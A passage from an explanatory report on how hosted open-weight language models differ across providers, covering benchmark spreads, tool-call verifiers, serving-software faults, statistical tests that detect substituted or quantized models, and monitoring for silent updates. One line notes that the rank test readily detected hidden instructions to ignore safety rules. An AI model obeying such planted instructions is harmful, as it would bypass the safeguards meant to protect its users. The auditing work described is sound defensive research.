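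AISI's prices also predate DeepSeek's August increase. Even if the whole bill had risen 12-fold, as the peak price of cached input did, V4 Pro would cost about $3.40 per task, roughly a quarter of what Opus 4.5 cost. For security tasks it can reliably solve, V4 Pro would still be much cheaper than the closed model it matched.

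## The same weights served by different providers

Providers serving the same open-weight model can get very different results, although most of the scores above assume the model has a single level of ability. The most direct way to measure the difference is to run the same test on the model through every provider that sells it.

### gpt-oss-120b in August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025. Artificial Analysis soon tested it through eleven providers on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), running the test 32 times with each provider and asking for high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the median scores on 15 August and again five days later.

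| Provider | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

The year's two AIME papers have 30 questions in total, so 93.3% means 28 right answers and 36.7% means 11. Parasail got one fewer right than the leaders, which could be chance. Azure got four fewer, which Microsoft traced to an old version of vLLM, a free inference program, on its servers. That version ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so the model used medium effort whatever the customer asked for. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's score matched the leaders'.

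CompactifAI sells compressed models and said in a press release, which Willison found, that they kept their original accuracy and cut inference costs by 50 to 80%. On this test, the compressed model lost 17 of 28 right answers. In controlled experiments, rounding to 4 bits usually lowers scores by a point or two, and OpenAI already publishes most of gpt-oss-120b's weights at about 4 bits. CompactifAI must therefore have done something more drastic than 4-bit rounding, or also had a fault in its software.

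Willison concluded that customers can't predict an endpoint's performance even if they know its quantization. They also can't check its performance by comparing answers word for word, because output varies between runs even at temperature zero. OpenAI has since added a compatibility test to the model's code repository so providers can check details such as the format of tool calls.

### Comparing tool calls with the official service

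Tool calls are a stricter test of serving software than mathematics, because an agent's software can use a call only if the model names a real tool and fills in the right fields. After users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls, Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API.

The first measure is how often the provider and the official service agree on when to call a tool. Precision is the share of the provider's calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the provider also made. The verifier combines them into an F1 score:

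F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is twice the number of requests on which both services called a tool, divided by the two services' total calls. In one test of vLLM, the vLLM server called a tool on 1,325 requests and the official service on 1,274. Both called a tool on about 1,086 of the same requests, so precision was 82%, recall was 85% and F1 was 83.6%.

The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of a provider's calls with a valid format. The table gives some results from 15 November 2025 for Kimi K2 0905, the September version of the model. The verifier gives exact F1 scores only for providers below 80%.

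| Deployment | Requests with a tool call | F1 | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 80% or more | 96.7% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 80% or more | 72.5% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |

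A provider can do well on one measure and badly on the other. All of Groq's calls had a valid format, but its F1 score implies that it made only about 63% of the calls that the official service made. Nebius made about 38% of them. Together AI called tools at roughly the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. At that rate, an agent that needed five valid calls in a row and couldn't retry would succeed about 19% of the time.

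Moonshot's own service gives different results from run to run because the model samples its tokens at random. When Moonshot ran the official API several times, F1 averaged 84% and once fell to 82.7%. A perfect copy of the service would therefore score about 84%, and Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which the verifier runs at a higher temperature, the average was 76% and the threshold was 73%.

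The F1 scores measure how closely a provider matches Moonshot's service, not whether it is correct. If Moonshot's service calls a tool needlessly, a provider that doesn't call one scores lower. Moonshot also competes with the providers it tests. This matters less for the format results, since anyone can check whether a call has the required fields, but a call with a valid format can still request the wrong thing.

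A provider's result for one model is a poor guide to its result for another. On the same day, DeepInfra's tool calls were 100% valid with K2 0905 and 86.9% valid with K2 Thinking. With K2 Thinking, Chutes had the opposite problem to Nebius and called tools too often, on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official service.

### How serving software breaks tool calls

Developers publish the weights with a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into a single text that the model takes as input, with markers showing who is speaking. If the template and the inference software are incompatible, the model receives a garbled prompt.

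vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer traced several such faults. On the first run of Moonshot's test, Kimi K2 0905 on vLLM produced only 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from the official service. The engineer then built the prompts outside vLLM and sent the finished text straight to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights weren't to blame.

There were three faults:

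- **A missing marker.** The template had an option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the options that it explicitly declares, and Kimi's template accepted this one without declaring it. vLLM silently dropped the option, so the prompt stopped after the user's message and the model often carried on the text instead of answering.
- **Stray code in the prompt.** When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list containing an empty piece of text. The template expected plain text and printed the list into the prompt, brackets and all.
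- **Unfamiliar identifiers.** Kimi K2 expects each past tool call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:0". If the conversation contained "search:0" instead, the model sometimes imitated it. vLLM's software couldn't read the shorter form and threw away a call that was otherwise valid.

After Moonshot corrected its template and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007. Although the corrected version worked better, its schema accuracy (the valid share of all calls) fell from 88% to 76%, because the model was now making over five times as many calls and some of the new ones were faulty.

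Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent. The official API also renames old identifiers before passing them to the model. Its perfect format score therefore reflects the whole service, including two safeguards that don't come with the downloaded weights.

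Four of the lowest-scoring providers had valid-format rates between 72.0% and 72.9%, close to those of the free inference programs SGLang (73.1%) and vLLM (76.0%). These providers may have run free software without format enforcement, though the results alone can't confirm it.

Self-hosters can have the same problems. Someone who downloaded Kimi K2 before Moonshot corrected the template needs to update that file, but not the weights, to get the better results.

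### A broader test for Kimi models

Moonshot extended its checks when it released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had been reporting odd benchmark scores since K2 Thinking, many of them caused by wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode and a fixed value for top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. It also checks that the user's software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Moonshot still found widespread differences between its own API and other providers' endpoints.

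The new Kimi Vendor Verifier has six parts. The first checks that an endpoint enforces the required settings, and a provider must pass it before continuing. A five-minute test of whether the model can read text in images catches gross faults, and a longer test checks how the software prepares images. The AIME questions require long answers, which can expose cache errors and damage from quantization that wouldn't show up in short answers. The last two parts are the tool-call test and SWE-Bench, a test of coding agents that Moonshot runs but hasn't published with the rest.

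Running all the tests in sequence took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $480. A provider can easily afford this for each new release, but few customers would repeat it for every endpoint they consider. Moonshot says it will publish providers' results and give providers early access to models so they can fix faults before launch.

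### Speed, limits and errors

Providers serving the same weights also differ in ways other than accuracy. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models from October to December 2025, using request logs and measurements from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to many providers. About 89% of the requests came from within China.

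They argue that a model's name doesn't identify what a customer is buying, and that comparisons should treat provider, model, task and time as one unit. The task determines which properties matter. An endpoint that accepts 128,000 tokens is useless for a 200,000-token document, however cheap or fast it is. For a short chat, that limit makes no difference, and the wait for the first token matters more. Time matters because providers keep adjusting their systems. For several models, the wait for the first token was shorter in the last week of the study than in the first week after launch, so an early measurement soon goes out of date.

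Listed prices varied least, and for popular models most were within 5% of the official price. The delay before the first token, the generation speed and the maximum context length all differed much more, and the official service wasn't always the fastest. Some providers handled more than a million calls with under 0.3% of responses counted as slow, while others with less traffic had nearly 5%. Li and colleagues didn't publish the threshold for "slow", so customers can use these rates to rank providers but not to estimate how long they will wait.

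Providers also reported errors inconsistently. Some returned an empty answer with the code that normally means success. Others put an error message inside a successful response, or reported a failure of their own server as a fault in the customer's request. These inconsistencies can distort benchmarks as well as break applications. If an evaluator's software treats an empty response as a wrong answer, the model's score falls even though the service was at fault. If the software leaves out every failed request, the score doesn't measure the service's reliability.

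Many applications also depend on a particular API format, which limits their choice of provider. Of 18 providers, an average of 12.2 offered each tested model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, but only 3.6 offered it through an Anthropic-compatible one.

#### What routing achieved

A router can take advantage of these differences. It first excludes providers that lack the right interface or enough context, then chooses among the rest by price, speed and risk. Li and colleagues estimated the benefit for two models:

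- For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, routing cost 4,577 yuan, compared with 7,355 yuan at official prices, a saving of 37.8%.
- For about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, average generation speed was about 90% higher than through the official service.

A large saving is possible even when most prices are close together, because a router needs only one cheaper provider. But the first result compares listed prices and leaves out the cost of retries and failures. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, so they have an interest in showing that routing saves money, and they acknowledge the conflict. The researchers didn't test whether the chosen providers gave equally good answers. If a cheaper endpoint completed only 62% as many tasks as the official one, the saving on Qwen3-32B would disappear.

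### Has the spread shrunk?

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how much of a model's accuracy each endpoint preserves. The firm runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and gives each endpoint a percentage of that reference result. The three tests cover tool calls, hard academic questions and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives them equal weight:

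accuracy = (tool calls + hard questions + long documents) / 3

where each term is the endpoint's score divided by the reference score. On the tool-call test, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% against the reference's 37%, or 59% of the reference. An endpoint that matched the reference on the other two tests would have an overall accuracy of 86%.

The latest figures for gpt-oss-120b come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Those for the other models come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* and *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*.

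| Model | Date (2026) | Endpoints scored | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | November | 15 | 78% (Google Vertex) | 104% (Amazon) |
| GLM-5.2 | October | 11 | 73% (DeepInfra) | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August | 9 | 97% (DeepInfra) | 107% (DeepSeek) |
| Kimi K3 | November | 11 | 95% (Databricks) | 101% |

A provider can score above 100% because the reference is just one deployment. The provider may have better software, or may have scored higher by chance.

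The spread between providers is now small for some models. Kimi K3's endpoints are all within about 5% of the reference, much better than Kimi K2's providers did on tool calls a year earlier. Moonshot's verifier may have helped, but it doesn't cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose providers were about as consistent. More experience with large models and better free software could also explain the improvement.

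Endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b show little sign of progress. In August 2025, all of them except CompactifAI's scored at least 86% of what the leaders did on the AIME. More than a year after the model's release, two are at 78% and 81% on the new index, though its questions are harder and Artificial Analysis chose them to expose differences between endpoints. Amazon had one of the lowest scores in 2025 and now has the highest. In October, the firm's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API 服务商基准测试与分析* had put the lowest endpoint at 72%, but the rise to 78% may not be a real improvement, because nearly every provider's score went up over that period, during which the firm corrected two answers in the long-document test and changed the model that marks it.

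The faults have also been seen before. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints still produce far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same effort setting, as Azure's did in 2025. Some GLM-5.2 providers limit output length, which cuts the model off before it finishes reasoning. The most restrictive scored at most half the reference result on the hard questions. The reference can also need repairs, and Artificial Analysis had to install a fix for the part of SGLang that reads tool calls before testing Meta's Muse Spark Open.

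Precision labels don't predict which endpoints will do badly. DeepInfra and Nebius both list 4-bit versions of GLM-5.2, but DeepInfra's scored 73% and Nebius's scored 100%. DeepInfra's was also the cheapest endpoint for that model, so a router that selected by price alone would have used the least accurate one.

Accuracy alone is also not enough for choosing a provider. DeepInfra's endpoint for gpt-oss-120b preserved 98% of the reference accuracy at one of the lowest costs per task, but 31.6% of requests to it failed, and tasks took 86 minutes on average, compared with less than one minute on Cerebras. Prices no longer cluster as they did in the AI Ping study. In August, before DeepSeek raised its prices, the most expensive V4 Pro endpoint cost 10.9 times as much as DeepSeek's own. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports a 76.7-fold range in cost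 per task across 28 endpoints.

### What a benchmark score describes

A benchmark score for an open-weight model applies to one deployment at one time. Developers usually publish scores from their own set-up, and a customer who rents the model elsewhere may get worse results. An evaluator who used Azure in early August 2025 would have scored gpt-oss-120b 13 points too low on the AIME. This difference came from the deployment rather than the weights, and it is larger than many of the gaps between open and closed models. Buyers should test the endpoint they intend to use and repeat the test after changing provider.

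Closed models have much less of this variation when only the developer serves them. But many are also available through cloud platforms, which can differ in software, hardware, limits and default settings. Even a single developer may run the same model in more than one way. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* reports that OpenAI previewed a faster tier of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. The two tiers may be equally accurate, but customers would have to test both to find out.

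Customers of a closed model can run statistical tests to see whether its outputs differ between platforms. If they do, the customers can't tell which platform is at fault, because they have no published weights to use as a reference.

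## Tests of whether a hosted model is the one named

Customers of an open-weight endpoint can compare it with the published weights, but they can't verify the model just by checking whether the answers match word for word. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several providers of two small open models and to their own copies, all set to always pick the most likely token. The providers' answers never exactly matched those from the copies.

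### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation comes from random sampling at temperatures above zero, and the rest comes from rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each value, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

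The order in which a server adds numbers depends partly on other customers' requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an explanation by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A GPU will often give the same result every time it processes the same batch, but a server groups whatever requests arrive together. Its software may add numbers in a different order for a batch of 10 than for a batch of 50, so the scores for one customer's next token can shift slightly with the traffic.

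At temperature zero, such a shift matters only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. If it reverses their order, the model continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be very different. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this noise is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

Besides batching, reusing stored results for the start of a prompt can change a server's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines these differences using requests sent one at a time, so that other traffic couldn't interfere. Some APIs also accept a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable, but it doesn't affect rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI, which offers a seed, still warns that identical requests may get slightly different outputs.

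Engineers can make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows it down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed the fixed order cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Few providers have a reason to accept that loss, so auditors have to work with answers that vary.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Instead of comparing single answers, an auditor can collect many from each source and ask whether both sets come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. If P is the reference model and Q is the endpoint, the null hypothesis is that

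P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y

The auditor tests the hypothesis that the hosted model and the named model give every possible answer with the same probability. The auditor collects a set of answers from each and rejects the hypothesis if the two sets differ more than chance would easily explain. A test has a false-alarm rate, usually 5% or less, and a power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference.

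Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference answers, q and q′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is the average over all such pairs, and k measures similarity. If the sources are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, and the terms cancel on average. The best of the several similarity measures the researchers tried counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

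Suppose the reference model answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the endpoint answers "a blue car" and "a blue bus". The two answers from each source match in two positions, while answers from different sources match in 0.5 positions on average, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

A permutation test shows whether 3 is unusually large. It pools the answers, divides them again at random and recalculates the MMD. If the sources are the same, the original division should look like any other. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways:

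| Division | Matches within each pair | Average matches between pairs | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| the red car, the red bus / a blue car, a blue bus | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| the red car, a blue car / the red bus, a blue bus | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the red car, a blue bus / the red bus, a blue car | 0 and 0 | 1.5 | −3 |

The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as large as the original's. Here it is one in three, so four answers are too few to show that the models differ. Hundreds of answers can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so the software samples perhaps a thousand divisions. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues instead drew both sets from the reference model 1,000 times to see how large the MMD becomes by chance. This method needs more reference answers but can have higher statistical power.

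The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The test had to detect lower precision and watermarking, in which a provider subtly biases word choice so that it can later recognise its own output. The hardest change to detect was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which providers widely regard as acceptable. Replacing the model with one from another family was easy to detect, even when the test compared characters instead of tokens.

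### Llama endpoints in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models at nine providers. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

These results are out of date, because the models are old and providers have changed their software many times since. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and states that Together did not see the research before its release.

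Failing the test doesn't prove that a provider used a different model. In a printed example, Perplexity's answers resembled one another much more than the reference model's did. A different sampling setting could cause this even with the right weights. Still, the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those produced with Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

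A hosted model's outputs can differ statistically from those of the named model without being worse. On HumanEval, a programming test, larger statistical distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. A buyer who cares about results still needs a benchmark, but the MMD test can detect changes on tasks that software cannot mark.

### Small changes and false alarms

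Cai and colleagues repeated the test under harder conditions. When a provider replaced a smaller model with its 8-bit version, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The test worked better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by using the 8-bit version for only a fifth of the answers, which again reduced the power to about 5%.

These results don't contradict the median of 77.4%, which includes changes that are easier to detect, such as watermarking. Cai and colleagues also used the permutation method, which can lose some power. But they considered a provider that is trying to cheat, which Gao and colleagues did not. Such a provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

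Other checks were no better at detecting 8-bit versions. Classifiers trained to distinguish text written by the 8-bit versions from text written by the original models were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could usually make it claim another identity. Benchmark scores were also close, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit version scoring 77.8%.

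Cai and colleagues also argue that harmless differences in software can cause false alarms. Their evidence is weak, since they cite Gao and colleagues' measurements of Together AI, which passed every test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has a better example. The MMD test rejected Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

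### Ranking each answer against the reference

Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid these weaknesses. It asks the endpoint each question only once and can use ordinary questions from real users, so a provider would find it hard to recognise. For each of 100 prompts, it works as follows:

1. The auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model.
2. The local copy scores every answer. At each position, the software ranks all possible tokens by probability, finds the rank of the token that appears in the answer, and takes the logarithm. The score is the average, so an answer made entirely of first choices scores zero.
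3. The auditor calculates the share of the 100 local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 73 of the local ones, its rank r is 0.73. When both models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model will tend to produce too many ranks in some part of that range, often near 1, because the local copy finds its choice of words unusual. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the unevenness of n ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, as

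ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Each term compares a rank with the place it would have if the ranks were perfectly evenly spaced. Zhu and colleagues tested this method and MMD against quantized substitutes, varying the substitute's share of the answers from none to all. The table gives the power averaged over those shares. A test that rejected 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

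| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test is better at detecting 4-bit versions, but neither test reliably detects 8-bit ones. The 8-bit versions behave almost exactly like the originals, which makes them mostly harmless and is partly why they are hard to detect. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank test scored at least 0.86 against all of them.

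### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests assume that an honest provider uses the same settings as the auditor. But providers choose their own defaults for temperature and system prompts, and some apply penalties that discourage repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore compares an endpoint with a range of legitimate set-ups. An endpoint fails only if none of these set-ups could plausibly explain its answers.

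This reduces false alarms but unavoidably makes substitutes harder to catch. With the recalibrated thresholds, the MMD and rank tests never detected a provider that used a cheaper model for 10% of 200 requests. TokenRhythm had to adapt both tests for this comparison and proposes a competing test, so its results may somewhat understate how well they detect substitution.

TokenRhythm distinguishes changed settings, which make all the answers slightly more or less surprising under the claimed model, from occasional substitution, which makes a few answers very surprising. The software first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole set, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

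The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the named model. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. It failed completely in one of the others, where the provider replaced Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's own platform. A recent model from the same family may be the easiest substitute for a dishonest provider to hide.

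Special hardware could make these tests unnecessary. Some Nvidia GPUs can run a model in a protected area and let customers verify which software and weights are running there. In Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output by less than 3%. But it only works if providers offer it and customers trust the chip maker.

### Closed models have no public reference

Outsiders can't check a closed model in any of these ways because there are no published weights to compare against. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes using a trusted endpoint as the reference instead. A customer could then compare a reseller's version of a closed model with the developer's service. That might expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the developer has changed the model for everyone.

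For that, a customer can compare an endpoint with its own past. The MMD test can do this, using old answers as the reference, but repeating it every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way. They send a single letter, "x", and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Rounding makes these numbers vary from one request to the next, so the method averages them over several requests. If a_i is token i's average in the earlier period, b_i its average in the later one and n the number of tokens, the test statistic is

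S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

A permutation test then measures how often random splits of the same responses give a value at least as large. One token is enough because fine-tuning and quantization change weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its predictions for almost any prompt.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The detection score below is the probability that an altered model gives a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs are for sending each test's prompts once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

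| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is lower cost. Each comparison in the experiment used ten responses per prompt from each version. At one response per prompt per hour, collecting ten would take ten hours.

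#### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues used their method to check 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 on open-weight models and three on closed ones. They also monitored many more open endpoints, so these counts alone don't show that open models change more often. But OpenAI's and xAI's own endpoints had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about 0.1 per endpoint per year, while the other providers' endpoints had 36 in 33.1 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. Customers who rented open-weight models therefore got less stability than they might have expected.

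Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The team set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but two were duplicates on free and paid versions of the same model, and one was probably only a superficial change in how the provider displayed tokens. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

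The method also works only where a provider returns log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also withdraw access at any time. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter to specify at least 16 output tokens, which made the one-token test impossible there.

#### Tracking changes from text alone

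A follow-up, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoids the need for log probabilities by using prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by d, and no others are in the running, the first appears with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose two tokens have tied scores, so each appears half the time, and an update raises the first token's score by 0.05 relative to the second's. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises only to 51%, and detecting that change would take thousands of replies. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to 99%, and a few dozen replies would be plenty.

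Such prompts are fairly easy to find. The software sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The researchers tried 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them. Their test costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that rely only on text. It requires setting the temperature, which is no longer possible with several leading closed models.

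### What happens to users when a service changes

A sensitive test may detect a change that makes no difference to a user's work. Longer records of performance on particular tasks are better evidence of harm. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave GPT models the same prediction task at several points over 18 months. The models had to estimate a material's band gap, which helps determine how well it conducts electricity, from its chemical formula. The largest departure from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

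Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change in the GPT-4o endpoint on 20 November 2024. The smaller figures are harder to interpret because the researchers sampled each answer ten times at a low temperature, so some of the variation could be chance, and they didn't track an open-weight model with fixed weights for comparison. The study is strong evidence that one version change disrupted a scientific measurement, and weaker evidence of steady drift.

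A service can also get worse by accident. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe Anthropic's report on three faults that affected Claude in 2025. One sent up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and another put stray characters into answers. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, the problems went undetected for weeks.

An outside test of the output text might well have missed the routing fault, because the MMD test failed when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit model. Log-probability tracking wasn't possible either, since Anthropic's API didn't return log probabilities when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. Customers with automatic tests of their own tasks had a better chance of noticing the fault.

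#### Behaviour and capability

The best-known study of drift is by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared versions of ChatGPT from March and June 2023. They found large changes in the prime-number scores, and a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study explicitly compared two different versions, so it doesn't show that a fixed version drifted. Chishti and colleagues nevertheless describe the fall as a decline without any change of version.

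Critics also objected that the study treated a change in behaviour as a loss of capability. The test ran each reply unedited, and the June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code, so a correct program could fail. The fall to 10% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The marks were still a serious problem for anyone whose software ran the replies directly, although a line of code could have removed them.

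Chishti and colleagues saw similar problems in a small test of seven Claude models. Some added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The researchers advise companies to test every new version before adopting it and to set a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, such as security or output format. A single average score could rise even if the new version no longer produces the format that a company's software depends on.

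### Dated versions and retirement

Customers can avoid some unexpected model changes by requesting a dated version instead of a general name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how much nine developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes. All nine developers put version numbers or dates in model names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one version. Only two publish which dated versions their general names currently refer to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

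Eight of the nine keep a public record of changes, but these records cover launches and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Abraham and Bucknall examined documents rather than models, so their findings show how little customers can learn about updates but don't measure how often updates happen. One person did the scoring, and a co-author later checked the evidence.

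A dated model version fixes at most the weights, and the filters, hidden instructions and software around them can still change. Even so, Chauvin and colleagues found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's API between June and December 2025.

None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety tests. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API sells gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't specify which dated version produced its results. Six of the nine also have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it, so a customer who ran a thorough test might be breaking the contract. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to letting customers confirm which model they are using. It labels each deployment with a code calculated from its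 contents, which changes if the contents change, and keeps old deployments available.

Even a stable version lasts only until the provider retires it, and companies may retire the same model at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one version of its Command R model about 11 months before Bedrock was due to. A customer who needs more time can sometimes move to another host, though the service there may differ. For instance, Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.

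Before a closed model becomes unavailable, customers can save several of its answers to each prompt in a fixed set and compare them with the replacement's answers. A statistical test will almost certainly find a difference, since the replacement is a different model. The saved answers are more useful for finding out which tasks the new model does worse on and whether the old prompts need rewriting.

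## Surveys, traffic records and company reports

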